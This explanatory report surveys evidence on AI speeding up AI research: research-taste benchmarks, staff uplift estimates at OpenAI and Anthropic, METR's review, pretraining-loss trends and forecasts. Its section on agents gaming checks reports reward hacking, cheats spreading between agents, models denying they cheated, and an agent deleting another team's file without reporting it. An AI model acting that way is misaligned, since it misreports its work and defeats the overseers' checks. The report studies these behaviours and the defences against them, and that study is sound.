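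Forty-three projects is a small sample, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now more than two years old. The result is better evidence about judges than about today's models. Experts who read only the proposals preferred the AI ideas, but that preference disappeared once the experiments were run. A model trained to imitate those experts would have learned the same preference.

### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

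In a more recent test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had rated at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both ratings. Researchers outside that person's discussion favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time.

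The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the 92 pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. Someone tossing a coin would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 coin-tossers would average about 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is a small sign of real ability. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leading models on general tests of agents, scored near chance.

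Some of the shortfall may come from models misreading the task. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, so it must have got only about four of the other 18 right. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged proposals on that basis anyway. When Baig's team hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Developers could probably train models not to do this, though 18 pairs are too few to show how much it would help.

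### What agreement with experts measures

Before they discussed anything, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so it is worth asking what a model learns by agreeing with them. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

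Agreement of 77% implies that each judge is right about 87% of the time, while agreement of 53% implies only about 62%. On the same assumptions, Fable 5's 60% match with labels that are themselves 87% accurate would mean it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. Baig's team chose the 92 pairs for being clear-cut, so this result doesn't show that the model judges as well as a lone researcher. Still, the gap between models and people is less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

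The calculation also assumes that the researchers make independent mistakes. All ten came from a fellowship programme and a research centre in the same small field. If they shared a mistaken belief about which methods work, they would often agree on the same wrong answer.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one person had misread the proposal. In 23%, people had different expectations about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and no experiment could determine which weights to use.

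Using citations to test research taste avoids the need to recruit judges. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) asked models to predict which papers would gain citations faster, and the models did badly. But Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste. A fashionable paper can gain them quickly without helping anyone build a better model.

### Training a judge on results

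Aschenbrenner hoped that models could learn taste from the outcomes of experiments instead of people's opinions. Jiaxin Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of ideas from published papers, along with results showing which idea had done better on a benchmark. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers.

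On ideas published after the model's training data ended, the system picked the winner 77% of the time, while untrained models did no better than guessing. On a set of language-processing ideas, the system scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%. This is the best evidence that models can be trained to judge research ideas, and it suggests that expert performance at this skill is easy to exceed.

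The system's accuracy was 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which matter more to a company choosing its next experiment. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the system can't replace trials. If one idea in each pair works and the other fails, a team that picks at random needs two trials per success on average. A team that follows the system needs about 1.6, so it saves roughly a fifth of its compute.

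Predicting an experiment's score is harder than predicting a winner. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models descriptions of 1,173 AI experiments and the results of earlier experiments in the same project, then asked for the next score. They measured each error relative to how much scores had typically been changing in that project. Guessing that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.61, while random variation would leave a perfect predictor with an error of at least 0.21. Models with no special training for the task have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it in about 2030.

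### Choosing the next experiment

The main part of TasteVal comes closer to a researcher's work. Each of its eight tasks sets a problem in AI research, such as choosing data for pretraining. The model decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but it can't write code, so a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to direct the same agent, with the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. The results therefore compare the quality of decisions, with little influence from coding skill.

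Researchers measured how much chip time a model needed to match the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, equivalent to matching their 40 hours of experiments in about 17. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.4 times, but the model is more efficient even at the low end. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

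Final scores have risen more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no clear acceleration. Improvements usually become small and slow late in a project, so a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. The three-month doubling time therefore partly reflects the choice of measure.

These results are hard to reconcile with TASTE. Claude Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best experts on a subset of four TasteVal tasks, yet it did no better than chance at matching safety researchers' preferences in TASTE. The two cover different fields, and the TASTE labels are noisy. TasteVal also gives the model a score after each experiment, so a model that chooses badly gets a low score within hours and can change course, whereas in TASTE it has to judge ideas before anyone has tried them.

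Jaffe and Sherburn also ran those four tasks without showing the models their scores, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see their scores. The models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which was often a poor guide to the hidden test.

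Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest human participants first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random starting weights. In the learning-rate example, where the new recipe won by 0.004 and identical runs differed by 0.003, a researcher with Fable 5.1's habits might well have adopted the recipe based on one run.

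Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions. People and models both succeeded mainly by combining or adapting known methods, which fits Clark's view of most AI research. TasteVal therefore can't show whether models would recognise a new idea worth pursuing, and its tasks leave out choosing the problem.

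### How much judgment cheap trials can save

TasteVal measures taste in terms of compute, which bears on the claim that enough trials can replace taste. Doubling a model's efficiency is equivalent to doubling the time it can spend on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep reasoning between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient for 53% more money, although the gain could be due to chance. In some of those runs, it wrote down predictions and set conditions in advance for stopping an experiment.

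So a company can make up for mediocre taste with more chips, or for scarce chips with better taste. But running more trials won't correct a judge that misreads the results. In the opening example, doubling the number of proposals would make the company with the weaker judge deteriorate faster.

Better judgment could also ease the compute bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues had concluded that AI was not yet speeding up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, but they left improvements in taste for later work. Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend in taste to the economists' model. If AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, the acceleration would sustain itself across most of the economists' range of assumptions. With a third of spending still going to people, it would not sustain itself if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Both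 results assume that taste improves as fast in a company's largest projects as in experiments on a single chip with a quick, clean score, which nobody has tested.

### When the agent games the check

Reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to pass a test without doing the job, is partly a failure of checking, because the shortcut goes undetected.

How often agents cheat now varies widely by model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, tests agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using,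 then finished without reporting it.

The low rates are encouraging because they suggest that training on scores doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. Earlier results, from July 2026, looked much worse. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. But the tasks were different, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't measure progress.

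A low rate of cheating in such tests doesn't mean that a model is trying to do what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the same GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one commentator's impression, but it is compatible with the 0.8% rate, because an agent can write to please a grader without doing anything that a test for cheating would detect. In research, writing to please the grader may do more damage than cheating.

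### Cheating that spreads

Agents that share their work can also learn bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming exercises that included a faulty automatic test. They were told not to get round the test, and they could report the fault instead.

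Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate get away with it. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports that 94% of these agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The habit carried over to new problems, even when the shared record was empty: 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

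Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". In another experiment, 34% of the agents cheated even though an AI reviewer rejected almost every improper solution. One explanation is that agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected solution. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it, so a company might do better to remove cheats from the shared record than to label them as rejected.

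Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures don't show how often an outbreak would start in practice. Google DeepMind had an unplanned outbreak when it set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to fool the grading program, and the trick spread in 27 minutes, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). Despite instructions not to cheat, 14% of the agents did, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

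In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% after a planted violation, but warnings from honest agents limited its spread. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Including some agents like this gives a team a form of checking that a team of identical, careless agents lacks.

### How far hidden tests help

The usual defence is to hide part of the test from the agent. An agent that has memorised the visible questions will then do badly on the hidden ones. In TasteVal, models see their scores on one set of data, but their final score comes from another. Other models also monitor the exchanges between the researcher and the programmer, and an AI auditor reads the records afterwards. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the four newest models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

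But an auditor or a person can miss things, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks. A program can reliably detect whether an agent has used one, so nobody has to interpret the agent's intent. This gives a trustworthy rate for the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find others.

Good hidden tests also take a lot of work to make. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each TasteVal task took about 30 hours to design and build. Agents and a person tried to break every task before the experts attempted it, and Jaffe and Sherburn revised or discarded the ones that failed. A company can justify that much work for a benchmark, or for a measure such as pretraining loss that it will use thousands of times. It is much harder to justify for a question a team will ask once, and the researcher's own judgment may then be the only check.

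## How much AI has sped up research inside AI companies

Benchmarks measure what agents can do on assigned tasks, not how much faster a company's own research goes when its staff use agents all day. The first careful attempt to measure this kind of speed-up, on ordinary software work, found a slowdown.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they already knew. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. With AI they took about 19% longer, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, attributes this misjudgment partly to inexperience with the tools.

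Developers can easily misjudge how much AI speeds them up, because they don't do the same task both with and without it. They have to guess how long the job would have taken without AI, and the guess may depend more on effort than on time. A developer who works at 84% of their usual speed but reports 120% overestimates their speed by a factor of about 1.4.

METR followed this up with later models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the newer data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to help a great deal. Suppose AI would cut five of a developer's ten one-hour tasks to 50 minutes each and the other five to 10 minutes each. If she withholds the second five, the study measures a speed-up of 1.2 times, when the true figure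 for all ten is 2 times.

Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time each task takes is a poor guide to how much they finish. An agent that takes 90 minutes to do a one-hour task looks like a slowdown, but a developer running three such agents finishes twice as much work as they would alone.

So there is no reliable randomised evidence on current models, and the 2025 trial studied maintenance of existing software, which is fairly different from AI research. For anything newer, outsiders rely on the companies' own measurements and on what their staff report.

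### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about fourfold in a March 2026 survey. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that informal reports had reached about twelvefold by November. If staff overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the trial, the true figures would be a little under three and a little over eight. But nobody knows whether people who use agents every day overestimate by that much, or by more.

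One difficulty is that people can interpret the question of how much AI speeds them up in different ways. Kwa describes colleagues at METR who had AI build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. If the page would have taken 20 hours by hand and took one with AI, the person who made it may feel 20 times faster, even though it may have been worth only an hour's work.

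Surveys can mislead in the other direction too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

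### OpenAI's agents at work

Usage data don't depend on anyone's memory. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. The median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's public prices, and researchers in the top tenth used more than $7,000.

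These figures measure inputs to research, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea adds far more to the total than one that fixes an important bug in ten minutes.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since, as have technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share. Planning would make up a small share of tokens even if agents did all of it, because a decision may take a page and the code to carry it out ten thousand lines. But OpenAI says that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

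Some of the most believable evidence in the report concerns how often OpenAI staff ask colleagues for technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments would not run. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have also fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. This evidence is harder to explain away than a survey answer because it shows a change in what staff did, but it covers only one part of their work.

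OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. The agents take up some of the existing researchers' attention, so 3.1 agent-workdays are not equivalent to three extra researchers.

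The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI warns that its compute had also grown significantly, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI published a second set of figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). By then, the top researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents.

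The failures are in coding, which is supposed to be agents' strongest skill. Leading models can finish tasks in METR's newest set that take a person about a week, but agents fail more often than not at jobs of half a day or less that OpenAI's researchers give them. Researchers may delegate harder or vaguer jobs than a benchmark contains, but a company would need agents to do those jobs.

### Eight times as much code

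Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

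Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. For example, a few lines of code can leak test text into the training data, and writing more code does not make up for that.

Kwa tried to work out what eight times the code would imply for research if the new code were as good as the old. He treats a researcher's output as the product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

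researcher uplift = *M*^*β*

Here *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. He takes *β* to be about half, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that code can partly stand in for other work. One might expect the answer to fall sharply if it cannot, but it hardly moves. If other work limited research strictly, engineers would have no use for more code than that work could absorb. They would write what they needed and spend the hours they had saved on the other half of the job, and total code could at most double. Since they merged eight times as much, either the extra code is worth a good deal or AI has made coding so fast that they have most of the day free for other things. Kwa's calculations for different elasticities of substitution between code and other work show the trade-off:

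| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The argument depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. They may code with agents more than the research needs, because it can be fun.

The estimate also assumes that a line of code represents as much work as it used to. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's for the same job, eight times the code is equivalent to 4.4 times as much human-written code. Kwa also adjusts for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets an uplift of between 1.8 and 2.1. But he doubts that longer code explains much of the recent rise, because AI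 was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times the old level early in 2026 and then to 8 times.

His central estimate is about 2.5, from coding agents alone. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

Even a correct figure for researcher uplift would overstate how much faster the company's models improve, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb that, if compute stays the same, the pace of research is proportional to researcher uplift raised to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.5 then makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5, so a company that produces eight times as much code could easily be progressing less than twice as fast.

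### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff study its internal data. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with records of training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

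METR published its conclusion on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

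METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the acceleration is probably smaller than it looks. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Measuring the acceleration is easier than determining how much of it AI caused. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches Kwa's estimate, but partly by luck, since his figure is for the spring and counts only AI's help with code.

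Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, so a finding of rapid progress could help its business.

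Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suspects that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to piece it together. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is some reassurance that METR did not simply find what it was looking for.

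### Other reasons Anthropic might have sped up

The blogger nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may have started to get the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning only a year after OpenAI did. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he points out that OpenAI's models began to gain points on the ordinary capabilities index about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, as they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models show a similar change in late 2025, but none in 2024.

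On this account, each company has doubled its pace once. If AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace on top of a gain from reinforcement learning, one might have expected the company to move about four times as fast as before.

METR already thought that other factors contributed in late 2025, so its attribution leaves some room for this. Its 80% is a judgment about what keeps the pace high now. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgment. Based on the public data alone, a late gain from reinforcement learning explains the timing at least as well as AI assistance does.

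Model size also matters, because Anthropic's Mythos models are a larger class than its Opus models, and a company can't repeat the gain from moving up a size at will. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope.

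According to Mowshowitz, including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and without them, Mythos could have been a single step with no change in the underlying rate. But dprkay notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and thinks they are different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

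In all these accounts except the single-step one, Anthropic is still progressing much faster than it used to. They differ mainly on whether the company's AI caused the speedup.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI did cause most of the acceleration, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Models improve because companies use more training compute and find methods that use it better. Suppose each of these used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, better methods would have to contribute three. Cotra's final estimate is that the discovery of methods has sped up by two to three times.

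Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments has not grown any faster, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so finding methods two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. The company will also have used up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month. Her very uncertain guess is that AI has now multiplied labour by about ten, as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passes outside.

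She finds it striking that staff report an uplift of about twelve. But the two figures are less independent than they seem, because anyone who believes the doubling and her model will tend to find the self-reports plausible. Both the doubling and the model are uncertain. With an acceleration of 1.4 instead of a doubling, the same assumptions about compute and labour give an uplift of a little over three, before accounting for discoveries getting harder. Whether even a tenfold uplift would compound depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

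### What Anthropic said about itself

Anthropic's published estimates changed quickly in 2026. In April, with Claude Mythos Preview, it said the acceleration was well short of a sustained doubling due to AI and came more from engineering than from research judgment. In August it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". By early November it had told prospective investors that it might imminently meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

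According to Cotra, Anthropic will consider the threshold met when progress is running, or is about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. She reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed it. AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7 in the arithmetic above, so the case is less clear-cut than she suggests, but the threshold requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

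METR had also read the private version of the August report, whose contents Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. It also wrote that an overall acceleration above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

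Anthropic's public wording was accurate but gave little sense of how close the company thought it was to its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

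Less than three weeks after METR's report on Anthropic, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which appeared to show a much bigger acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. They found that the break between the lines came in February 2026, after which loss fell about seven times as fast. At the old rate, the fall between February and November would have taken more than five years.

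Scaling laws suggest that if compute grows by the same factor each year, loss should fall by less each year. For example, if ten times the compute removes 11% of the loss above some floor, the next tenfold increase removes 11% of a smaller remainder. If loss instead falls faster over time, there must have been faster growth in compute, better methods, or both.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the burst came from a delayed scale-up, and describes it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The slope changes almost exactly when Spud, a model from about March 2026, appeared. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all the methods it had saved up and train several larger models in quick succession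 on chips it already had. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months.

He does not claim to be certain, but he thinks other explanations have to beat this one and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The older models give him some support. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026. So part of the later fall only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with GPT-4.5, presumably at much greater expense. Comparing the fast year with the slow ones also makes the speedup look larger. Averaged over the whole period from late 2022 to November 2026, loss fell by about 0.047 a year. The recent rate is a little over three times that average, compared with seven times the rate in the slow years.

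A catch-up can't continue indefinitely, so if OpenAI's pretraining loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate through 2027, two years of accumulated research will no longer explain it, and help from AI will look much more likely. AI could also have contributed to the catch-up, for example by fixing whatever had held pretraining back.

The measurement also has problems. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 900, the loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00 for a model that predicts the whole file equally well. An uncorrected change would hide real progress in 2024 and make the slow years look slower, but it would not create a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Ord worries that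 the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it has little test data. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts that this is the explanation.

### Why abilities did not jump with the loss

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with the company's own curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he considers loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A late gain from reinforcement learning may therefore explain Anthropic's rising capability scores but can't explain OpenAI's falling loss.

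Models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability, as GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 do. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 are another such pair, with capability scores of 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began falling much faster than its earlier trend, but neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor MCI, a similar index that METR uses, shows a matching break. If the faster fall in loss meant that AI research in general had become several times faster, we would expect to see some sign of it in what the models can do.

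On 5 December, METR offered a possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, in a note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with a mediocre loss may still score well if it uses long reasoning well. A model with a much better loss may gain less from reasoning for longer, which would shrink its advantage on tests that allow a lot of it.

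This is still a hypothesis. One test would be to limit every model to the same small number of output tokens, where the quality of pretraining should matter most. If scores under that limit also began to climb much faster in early 2026, the fall in loss would reflect a real gain in ability that the usual indexes miss. If they didn't, OpenAI's curve would be weak evidence that AI research has sped up close to sevenfold.

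## Forecasts since ChatGPT and how they have fared

No well-known forecast of fully automated AI research has reached its deadline yet, so people can check only the intermediate steps, such as an agent that does an intern's work, and how often forecasters have revised their dates.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, conducted eleven months after ChatGPT's launch. Respondents estimated when each of various AI milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to.

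| Milestone, without further human input | Even odds by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model so that it scores better on a set test | 2028 | Reached by early 2026 |
| Replicate a published machine learning study | 2035 | Close, at least when the agent has the original code |
| Answer a machine learning question in a paper good enough for a top conference | 2042 | Disputed |
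| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Reached in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Reached in 2026 |

The respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems about two decades later than it did, and only after it could write a good machine learning paper. The theorems came first, probably because a program can check proofs. When the survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category of answer was "computer and mathematical".

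Respondents also forecast when machines would be able to do an AI researcher's whole job. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) chart the answers by date, and this job comes after the open problem in mathematics, so respondents expected it after 2050. Yet a larger group gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Those tasks include AI research, so the two forecasts contradict each other.

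The forecast also depended on how the question was asked. People who named the year in which that chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several fixed years put it 34 years away. A forecast that doubles with the wording is a poor guide to the date, though neither wording produced a forecast close to what happened in mathematics.

### OpenAI's first plan and Aschenbrenner's date

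In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, a system that would work on keeping more capable AI under control. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left.

The four-year deadline is July 2027, so the forecast is technically still open. The automated researcher was a way to reach that goal and had no separate deadline. Part of the idea has since worked at a rival, Anthropic, whose agents reduced faults that people had already found and learned to measure.

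Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. That forecast is hard to prove wrong because the phrase could mean 30% or 70%. He also allowed a couple of extra years for automating the last tenth of the job. He expected further training to turn chatbots into agents, and that part of his forecast was more accurate than most people's predictions of the date.

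### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario with far more detail to check. In it, AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence, all during 2027.

Many readers thought the authors were predicting that this would probably happen by 2027. In November 2025, the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. These are compatible, since someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and a later date a 60% chance.

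*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, had put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had turned out well, but its section on mid-2026 had not. That section predicted that the Chinese government would have brought the country's AI projects together by then, and there was no sign that it had.

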